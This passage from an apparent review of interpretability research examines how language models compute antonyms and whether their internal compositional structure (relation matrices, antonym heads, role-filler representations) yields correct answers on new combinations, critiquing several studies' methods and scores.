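The matrix did fairly well on antonyms. Comparing them with comparatives makes them look worse than they should, because Hernandez and colleagues checked only the first token of each answer. "Smaller" may begin with the same token as "small", so a matrix that merely copied the word could score well on comparatives, but not on antonyms. The 95 different antonyms in the data also all begin with different tokens, so the matrix could not get credit for a wrong antonym that shared its first token with the right one. An offset alone did worse than the matrix for every category of relation, including the linguistic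 category, which contains antonyms.

To invert W, the researchers kept only its strongest directions, because the weak ones mostly added noise. Antonyms worked best with 243 directions, the most of any relation, compared with 68 for country to capital and 17 for guessing a gender from a first name. The number for antonyms may be high because "opposite" has to reverse many different scales, or simply because antonyms have many possible answers.

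These scores show that a matrix can summarise what GPT-J does with many adjectives once the prompt has made the relation clear. They don't show that the model contains a matrix for "opposite". W covers everything that happens between the word and the answer, including many heads and MLPs, and each relation needs its own W. The scores also don't explain how the model gets from the word "opposite" to the right computation.

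### Does the matrix contain the relation?

A matrix that gives the right answers might encode the relation, or it might read out something the model has already attached to the word. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying each relation's matrix to the subjects of every other relation. A matrix that encoded one specific relation should fail on the others.

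Many matrices also worked for relations other than their own. In GPT-J, the matrices that map occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to a stereotypical gender were largely interchangeable, with a faithfulness of around 65% in any combination. The occupation matrix even did better on characteristics than the matrix made for them. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed similar groupings. Christ and colleagues conclude that these matrices mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than encode specific relations. This would help explain how they could compress 47 matrices, containing about 788 million numbers in total, into a network with fewer than a million and get better accuracy than the original method.

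Antonyms formed a group of their own, in which the matrix for adjectives worked on nouns and the matrix for nouns worked on adjectives. One would expect this if the model had a general operation for reversing meaning, but also if each word's vector already included its opposite as a property, since the same matrix could then read out that property for both adjectives and nouns.

For facts about people and places, there is good evidence that the vector often already contains the answer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, predicted how faithful a relation's matrix would be without using the relation. They put each subject into a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and used the model's derivative, averaged over other subjects of the same type, to see which tokens the subject's vector would promote. They then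 checked how highly the model's own answer to the relation ranked.

Across 28 relations in the model OLMo-3-7B, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital. The ranking also predicted faithfulness in six other models. The correlation remained after the researchers accounted for how many subjects have the same answer and how common the answers are. They conclude that whether a matrix works depends largely on what the subject's vector already contains.

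*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers a theory of why this might be. The theory predicts that a subject's vector contains the answer to each relation as a component that a linear map can extract. In tests on real language models, such components appeared weakly in the input vectors and more strongly in the middle and late layers.

If adjectives work the same way, the vector for "small" already contains "large" by the middle layers. The model would then have a relation part, but "opposite" would only select among stored answers. Rohweder and colleagues left out adjectives because "small is known for" makes little sense, so their result doesn't show whether this is true of antonyms. Repeating their test with a neutral prompt that suits adjectives could show whether "large" is unusually easy to read from "small" before anything in the prompt indicates that an opposite is needed.

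#### Stored answers can be general

A model can look up a stored pair without having memorised a whole phrase. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that act as entries in a memorised addition table. One is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It is active in sums such as 36 + 59, but also in tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations.

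In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Volume numbers increase by one each year, so the model could add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does.

A link from smallness to largeness could be a stored entry of this kind. The model could use it for any request for an opposite, in any language or phrasing, so the antonym swaps cannot rule it out.

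### Antonym heads

Attention heads are a natural place to look for a mechanism that turns "small" into "large". When a head attends to a word, it multiplies the word's vector by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at another token. This matrix is called the *OV matrix*, after the output and value steps it combines. In some heads it copies the word, and it could also reverse the word's meaning.

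The LessWrong post *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* describes a search for such heads in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters. The author compiled 54 pairs of opposites, such as "true" and "false". For each head, the author passed each word's vector through the OV matrix, converted the result into scores for the 108 words, and counted how often the word's opposite scored highest.

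Eleven of the 13 models seemed to contain antonym heads. The best one in Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model, ranked the correct opposite first for a little over 60% of the words. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as giving "soft" for "loud" when the listed answer was "quiet". In the other two models, which were among the smallest, the top heads promoted words in the same category as the input, whether synonyms or antonyms. For "north", such a head might promote "south", "east" and "north" itself.

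#### What the negative eigenvalues mean

The author then examined the *eigenvalues* of the OV matrices. Multiplying a vector by a matrix M usually changes its direction, but for some vectors v it only changes the length or reverses the direction:

M · v = λ · v.

The number λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is 2, the matrix doubles v, and if λ is −1, it reverses v without changing its length. The reflection of size takes (1, 0) to (−1, 0), so the direction for size has an eigenvalue of −1. It leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the direction for what the words have in common has an eigenvalue of 1. Eigenvalues can also have an imaginary part, which corresponds to rotation.

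In nearly all the top antonym heads, the largest eigenvalues were negative and had almost no imaginary part. Their magnitude was close to 1, at least in the Pythia-1b head. These heads therefore reverse some directions with little stretching or rotation, much like a reflection. A random sample of other heads did not show this pattern, nor did a Pythia-1b head that promoted words of the same category. The remaining eigenvalues may preserve what opposites have in common, such as "north" and "south" both being compass directions.

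This is suggestive, but when the author tried to isolate the reversed directions and manipulate them, the results were inconclusive. The same matrix may also have to convert vectors from the model's input format to its output format, so a negative eigenvalue could partly reflect a difference between the two formats.

#### Removing a head

A head's OV matrix shows what the head would do with a word it attended to, but not whether the model relies on that head. To test this, the author gave four models a list of antonym pairs, one pair to a line, and replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time. Replacing the output of the head that had scored highest for antonyms generally made the model much worse at predicting the second word of each pair. In two models, it worsened predictions more than replacing the output of any other head.

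In the other two models, some other head mattered more. It may have helped the model find the opposite, or recognise from earlier lines that the list consisted of opposites, which the test also requires. The experiment shows that antonym heads contribute to the answer, but it can't separate recognising the relation from applying it.

It is also unclear what these heads do in ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that, across many kinds of text, heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely behaved as a narrow task suggested. One head, known for measuring the width of lines, also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776.

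Another head reverses a sign for a purpose unrelated to antonyms. When a sentence listed five cities as belonging to a country but one was foreign, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. The vectors for a country and its own cities normally point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but in the query and key vectors that determine where the head attends, the similarity was −0.47. Because a sign reversal can also help a head find the odd one out, it is not enough to identify an antonym head.

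### How "opposite" directs attention

An antonym head applies the same matrix to any word it attends to. In "The soup is hot, so let it", promoting "cold" would not help predict the next word. The head should be active only when the text calls for an opposite, and the relation part could control this by changing where the head attends.

Anthropic's original attribution graphs held the attention patterns fixed, so they could not show such a step. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues called the antonym circuit a kind of "counterexample" to their own method. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover this step.

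They use the fact that a head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors together, with a matrix in between:

score = (vector at the final token) · M · (vector at "petit").

Each vector is approximately a sum of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. With made-up numbers, suppose that the final token has an "opposite" feature with activation 2 and a "French" feature with activation 1, and that "petit" has an "adjective" feature with activation 3. If M gives the first pair a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.1, then

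score = 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 3.3.

Without the "opposite" feature, the score would fall to 0.3, and the head would probably attend to something else.

Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph. For the French prompt about "petit", a limited set of heads carried the influence of the "small" features to the "large" features. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in these heads' queries, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to give "petit" or similar words, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

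This largely fills the gap in the original graph by connecting the relation part to the heads that lead from "small" to "large", and the intervention shows that the connection matters for the answer. It also suggests that the two parts combine through the score, which multiplies a feature of the relation by a feature of the word, so neither has much effect without the other.

The method leaves some of the gap open. It explains a head's score for one token, but the attention that token receives also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. It uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the contributions that pass through MLPs are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues report only one antonym prompt and don't say whether the same heads handle "hot" or "early".

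#### A complication for the synonym swap

The result also makes the original swap of antonym features for synonym features harder to interpret. In the follow-up, suppressing "opposite" features in the attention heads was enough to produce near-synonyms, without adding any synonym features. The model may repeat the adjective, or give a word close to it, by default when nothing reverses its meaning.

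The synonym features may still have contributed to the original swap, since the answer changed only when they were at about 4 times their normal strength. One could test this by suppressing the antonym features by the same amount without adding the synonym features. If the model still gave a synonym, the swap would show that the antonym features are necessary for reversing the word, but not that the model had applied a second relation to it. A replacement such as "comparative form" would be a better test, because the model is unlikely to answer "smaller" by default.

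### Reversing the sentiment of a sentence

Copying and reversing also compete when a model rewrites a sentence to have the opposite sentiment. In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) gave small models prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", where the next word should be one like "bad". They measured how much each component raised the score of the negative word relative to "good".

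The researchers found two mechanisms in GPT-2. The first preserves the original sentiment. Its main heads, in layer 10, bring information about "good" to the final token and favour repeating the word. The second changes the sentiment. A head in layer 7 brings over the label "Negative", other heads bring over information about "good", and MLPs in layers 8 and 9 help combine the label with this information to produce a new word. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions, depending on how they use the information from it.

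The preserving heads can also help, as they did when the prompt ended in "This movie is not" and the right continuation was "good". The researchers found similar heads in Pythia-410M and Llama 3.2 1B, although attention seemed to play a larger role in changing the sentiment in those models than in GPT-2.

They then changed how strongly individual heads acted. Multiplying what the layer-7 head took from the label "Negative" by a large number made the model more likely to choose a word with the new sentiment. So did multiplying what a preserving head took from "good" by a negative number, which reverses the direction of the copied vector. Doing both worked no better than amplifying the layer-7 head alone. In a more realistic test, GPT-2 had to rewrite whole sentences from film reviews. Amplifying the layer-7 head raised the share of rewrites with the opposite sentiment from under 50% to over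 90%, while the amount of rewriting changed by less than 10%.

This task is close to finding an opposite, but it doesn't require a reversal. The label "Negative" specifies the result, so the model could set the sentiment to negative without working out the opposite of "good". If the first number in a vector stands for sentiment, the two operations are

reverse: (x, y) → (−x, y)

set to negative: (x, y) → (−1, y).

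Reversing the sentiment and setting it to negative both take a good film at (1, y) to a bad one at (−1, y). They differ only when the original is already negative, because reversing would make it positive and setting would leave it negative. The prompts always asked for the sentiment that the original sentence lacked, so we cannot tell from them which operation the models used.

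## Does compositional structure inside the model lead to correct answers on new combinations?

Some networks seem to have separate parts for relations and contents but still fail on new combinations, though the clearest cases are small networks trained for a single task. In principle, a model with these parts should be able to answer combinations it never saw in training, because it needs only the parts and a way to combine them. If so, a model that succeeds on new combinations should also have the parts.

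### Adjectives and nouns

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared models' answers with their internal activity on phrases such as "small elephant". They used 12 open models from 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and three tasks:

- *AddOne* asks whether a sentence still follows after one removes an adjective. A runner who set a new record set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief is not necessarily the arrest of a thief.
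- *PLANE* asks whether an adjective carries over to a more general noun. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- *CompComb* asks which of two words is closer in meaning to a noun. A trenchcoat is a kind of coat, while a turncoat is a traitor.

The models' scores varied widely, and larger or instruction-tuned versions often did worse. On AddOne, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 78%, but 21% after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 13%. On CompComb, where guessing would give 50%, scores ranged from 45% to 96%.

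The internal measurements were steadier, staying above chance across models and layers and changing little from one version of a model to another. For AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the right answer from the model's activity at every fifth layer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". They conclude that the models reliably encode compositional structure but do not reliably express it in their answers.

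#### Scores from a constant answer

Some of the variation in the scores may have little to do with compositionality. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33% on PLANE, and three scored exactly 78.49% on AddOne. Different models rarely match to two decimal places unless they give the same answers, and the simplest explanation is that each of these models gave a single answer to every question.

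The scores are weighted F1 scores, which combine two rates for each possible answer: how often the model is right when it gives that answer (precision), and how many of the questions with that answer it gets right (recall). Suppose half the right answers are "yes" and a model always says "yes". Its precision on "yes" is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so

F1 for "yes" = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 2/3.

Its F1 for "no" is 0, and the weighted average is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3, or 33.33%. More generally, if a share p of the right answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores

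2p² / (1 + p).

This comes to about 78.5% when p is about 0.85. A model that always answered "no" would score only about 4% on the same questions.

Dhar and colleagues do not break down the right answers, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits both repeated scores. If it is right, the fall from 78% to 21% in Qwen2.5-Coder could come largely from a change in the model's default answer. The scores would then be weak evidence of whether either version can combine an adjective with a noun.

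#### What the probes detected

The probes predicted whether an inference is valid, which is not the same as finding one part for the adjective and another for the noun. A probe could do well on PLANE from the adjective alone, by learning that colour words usually carry over to a more general noun and size words usually do not.

The probes may also have learned part of the task themselves, since AddOne comes with 4,481 labelled training examples and PLANE with 60,012. Some information is also easy to read from any network that preserves its input. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) gives an example from a small network that learned arithmetic on numbers written in base 8, where the remainder after dividing by 8 is the last digit. Probes could read such remainders just as well from an untrained network with random connections. Training made a difference for information that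 combined several digits, such as the first digit of the result.

Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the encoded structure affects the answers. A more convincing test would be to train separate probes for the adjective and the noun, compare them with probes on an untrained copy of the model, and then change one part of the encoded structure to see whether the answer changes.

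### When decodable parts are enough

If decodable parts help a network generalise, networks that succeed on new combinations should have them. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Each task combined up to three of 16 modules, and the researchers kept some combinations out of training.

They described the tasks to the networks in six ways, including a list of the modules, an instruction in words, and a set of worked examples. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, all six led to near-perfect results on new combinations. Linear probes could also recover the modules from the networks' third layer. The researchers measured both performance on new combinations and recovery of the modules with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always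 guessing the average.

| Description of the task | Modules decoded from the description | Modules decoded from the network | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of modules | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last row is the most informative because it avoids the problem of probes that merely read the input. A linear probe could not recover the modules from the worked examples, so the network must have computed which modules were involved and represented them in a simpler form.

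However, every network in this comparison succeeded, so the comparison can't show that unsuccessful networks lack decodable parts. Redhardt and colleagues also report that, in text-to-image models, decodability correlates with failures to compose known concepts, which is more direct evidence of a link.

They also found that generalisation depends on which combinations appear in training. A network cannot learn a module that never appears, and it also fails to generalise if some modules appear only with one another. By analogy, a model trained on "opposite" only with words for size and "synonym" only with words for temperature would have little basis for finding the opposite of "hot".

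#### Decodable but not additive

Research on image models suggests that decodability alone is not enough for correct answers on new combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) distinguishes decodability from a stronger property, in which the vector for a combination is the sum of the vectors for its parts.

A small example shows the difference. Let a model represent three phrases by these pairs of numbers:

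- opposite of small = (0, 0)
- synonym of small = (1, 0)
- opposite of hot = (0, 1).

A probe trained on these three phrases would probably read the content from the second number, with a boundary at 0.5, halfway between the two words. If the vector for "synonym of hot" is the sum of its parts, it is (1, 1), and the probe correctly reads "hot". But if the model represents the phrase as (1, 0.2), the probe reads "small". A probe trained on all four phrases could move the boundary to 0.1 and get every one right, so the content is decodable, but only by a probe trained on the new combination. Later layers of the model have the same limitation, because they too must learn from the combinations in training how to read the vector.

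In the image models, additive structure appeared when the training data contained a wide variety of combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that this variety drove success on new combinations, and that more data alone did not. It also proves that, when the vectors are perfectly additive, two examples of each value of a concept are enough to generalise to all other combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that the vectors for different concepts must also be at right angles. It is unclear how far these results for images apply to words.

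### Meta-learning for compositionality

In 2023, Lake and Baroni answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a small network. They trained it on many small artificial languages in turn, a method they called *meta-learning for compositionality*. Each language has four content words, which stand for coloured discs, and three function words, which rearrange or repeat the discs.

For each question, the network receives examples from a language and must translate a new phrase. The examples might show that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue disc, and "dax blicket" three red discs. The network should then translate "fep blicket" as three blue discs. Word meanings change from one language to the next, so the network has to rely on the examples. Its connections stay fixed during the test.

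In the main test, the function words meant "thrice" (repeat three times), "surround" (put one disc on each side of another) and "after" (swap the order of two groups). One content word appeared only by itself in the examples, so any phrase that combined it with a function word was new. The network did very well, and Lake and Baroni described one version as perfectly systematic. GPT-4 got 58% on their task in 2023, which is little evidence about current models.

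#### Goodale and Mascarenhas's retest

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They first kept the same rules and examples and changed only the phrase to translate, testing 100 generated phrases with every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

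They examined one failure in detail. With English words in place of the invented ones, and blue as the colour whose word had appeared only by itself, the phrase is

red surround blue after blue thrice.

In "red surround blue after blue thrice", "red surround blue" gives red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" gives three blues. "After" puts the second group first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the assignments. Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this with "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which the network could translate. The comparison is a little unfair, because the answer to the easier phrase is six blue discs, which is correct even if the network gets the order wrong.

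Accuracy depended on the choice of words and colours, which should not matter. On the difficult phrase, accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

The researchers also changed the rules for function words, which in training could produce between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for repeating a disc any number of times in this range, though accuracy fell as the number rose. It could not learn a word that repeated a disc nine times or left it as a single disc, and it failed even to copy such translations when they were among the examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any rules that produced four discs. It could not reliably repeat a disc four times, even though it had been trained on three and five repetitions.

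Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a reply, but Lake suggested in correspondence that the order of the examples might be responsible for the mistakes. Shuffling them raised accuracy on the difficult phrase from 46% to 64%, which also means that the network is sensitive to an order that has no bearing on the answer. People are not perfectly systematic either, as Griffiths and colleagues argue, but nobody has tested people on the new phrases, so we don't know whether they would make the same mistakes.

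#### Two parts right and the whole wrong

Lake and Baroni had said they expected success only on languages like those in training, so the failure with nine repetitions fits their account. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues looked for failures that this limitation does not explain in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026). They trained their own copy of the network, which scored 95.2% on the standard test.

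That test included few new combinations of rule types. In 178 of its 200 languages, the three rule types had already occurred together in training, though with different words and colours. Even at phrase lengths used in training, accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word phrases to 64.5% on eight-word phrases.

The most revealing test used two functions: f, which reverses the order of its arguments, and g, which preserves it. The examples combined f and g in both orders, and the network could reproduce every example. It also correctly answered all phrases that used f three times, but none with the pattern f, g, f. In about 80% of those cases, it answered as if all three functions were f.

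The researchers then tested the two steps separately. They gave the network the inner part of the phrase by itself, and then the outer function with the correct inner result filled in. The network got both right 98.8% of the time. It could therefore carry out each step but not the whole sequence, like a language model with a compositionality gap.

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network substitutes new words into patterns it has practised and does not learn the rules themselves. This explains why it handled a new pairing of familiar rule types with 95% accuracy but had trouble with many small changes to the form of a rule. Their conclusion is convincing for this network. They also suggest that large language models may have the same problem, but their experiments can't show that. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can already chain four or five steps without writing them out.

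### A circuit that generalises

These tests examined only the networks' answers. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) looked inside a similar network, with two layers for reading the prompt and two for writing the answer. The network scored 98% on new questions.

Suppose the examples show that A is red, D is pink, and "A S D" means pink, red, so that S swaps its arguments. To translate "D S A", the network does roughly the following:

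1. One attention head finds each symbol of the question in the examples and marks it with its position in the question. D gets position 1 and A gets position 3.
2. Another head passes these marks from the symbols to their colours, so pink gets position 1 and red gets position 3.
3. Other heads work out from the example of S that the answer starts with the colour of the last symbol and ends with the colour of the first.
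4. The network reads off this order and outputs the colour marked with each position: first red, then pink.

When the researchers disabled the heads responsible for the first two steps, the later heads lost the information about position. The network therefore relies on something like Smolensky's roles and fillers, with positions as the roles and colours as the fillers. In this case, compositional structure does lead to correct answers on new combinations.

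The circuit also suggests why a network might handle new words but not new sequences of functions. The examples supply a single pattern, and the circuit's steps fill the places in it. No step passes the result of one function to another, as "the opposite of the opposite of small" would require. Willkomm and colleagues tested a different network, so this is only a possible explanation of their result.

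### Do related operations share circuits?

A network built from reusable parts should use some of the same components for related tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested this on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. For the string A B C D, for example,

- *copy* gives A B C D
- *echo* gives A B C D D
- *repeat* gives A B C D A B C D
- *reverse* gives D C B A
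- *swap* gives D B C A
- *shift* gives B C D A.

They trained a 58-million-parameter network on these operations and their combinations, so the results may not apply to a model trained on ordinary text. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of neuron activations that could reproduce the network's output when they replaced each remaining activation with its average.

They measured overlap as the number of activations in both circuits divided by the number in either. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* scored between 0.36 and 0.42 with one another. The largest circuit contained 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of

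0.39 / (2 − 0.39) ≈ 0.24.

Many of the lower scores could therefore be close to chance, depending on the sizes of the circuits, but the scores for *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* are clearly higher.

Circuits that shared components could not always do the same tasks. The circuits for *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* overlapped but did poorly on one another's tasks. The circuits for *echo*, *repeat* and *swap* could all copy a string, which suggests that they include the components needed for copying, but the *copy* circuit could not do their tasks.

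Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either. Neither the *repeat* circuit nor the *reverse* circuit could perform *echo*, but the merged circuit did so with 78% accuracy. Merging *swap* and *reverse* gave 33% accuracy on *shift*. Merging often lowered accuracy on the original tasks. For example, the *reverse* circuit's accuracy on its own task fell from 96% to 45% when it was merged with *swap*.

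The result for *echo* is surprising, but it isn't composition in the usual sense. Repeating A B C D and then reversing the result gives D C B A D C B A, whereas *echo* gives A B C D D. The full network could already perform *echo*, so the merger probably restored enough of the network to recover that ability. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that merging moves the network's activity towards a state it already uses for another task. To show that circuits compose, one would want to merge two of them and get a circuit that applies one operation after the other.

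### Roles and fillers in large language models

Much larger models also seem to represent which part fills which role. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for Smolensky's tensor products in seven language models. They learned a vector for each role and each filler, combined them using Smolensky's formula, and checked whether the result could replace the model's activity. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the replacement changed average accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

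They could also change a word's role while keeping all the words the same, unlike in the antonym swaps. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the economists were polite. Edits of this kind worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 types of edit to roles and fillers was 90%.

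To find out whether a model builds these pairings from separate parts, McCoy and colleagues left out some pairings when learning the vectors. For example, they might leave out every sentence with "scientist" as its subject, then predict the model's activity for such a sentence from the vectors for "scientist" and "subject". The predictions were generally much more accurate than they could have been if the model stored each pairing separately, except for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

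The researchers excluded these pairings only from their own analysis, so the models had probably read many sentences with scientists as subjects during training. The results therefore show that familiar combinations have a compositional structure, but not that a model can form the right representation for an unfamiliar one.

McCoy and colleagues explain how a network could have compositional structure and still fail on new combinations. In the word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues studied, king − man + woman lands near "queen". Each vector is a separate entry in a table, and training arranges the entries into this pattern. If "queen" never appeared in the training text, its entry would be arbitrary, and the pattern among the other words would not correct it. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why networks with compositional representations have often failed on new combinations.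 In a 2020 experiment, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

We do not know whether compositional structure inside current large models leads to correct answers on new combinations. Researchers could test this by teaching a model an invented noun that appears only as a subject, then using it as an object. If the vectors for the noun and for "object" predicted the model's activity and the model also answered correctly, its compositional structure would extend to a new combination.
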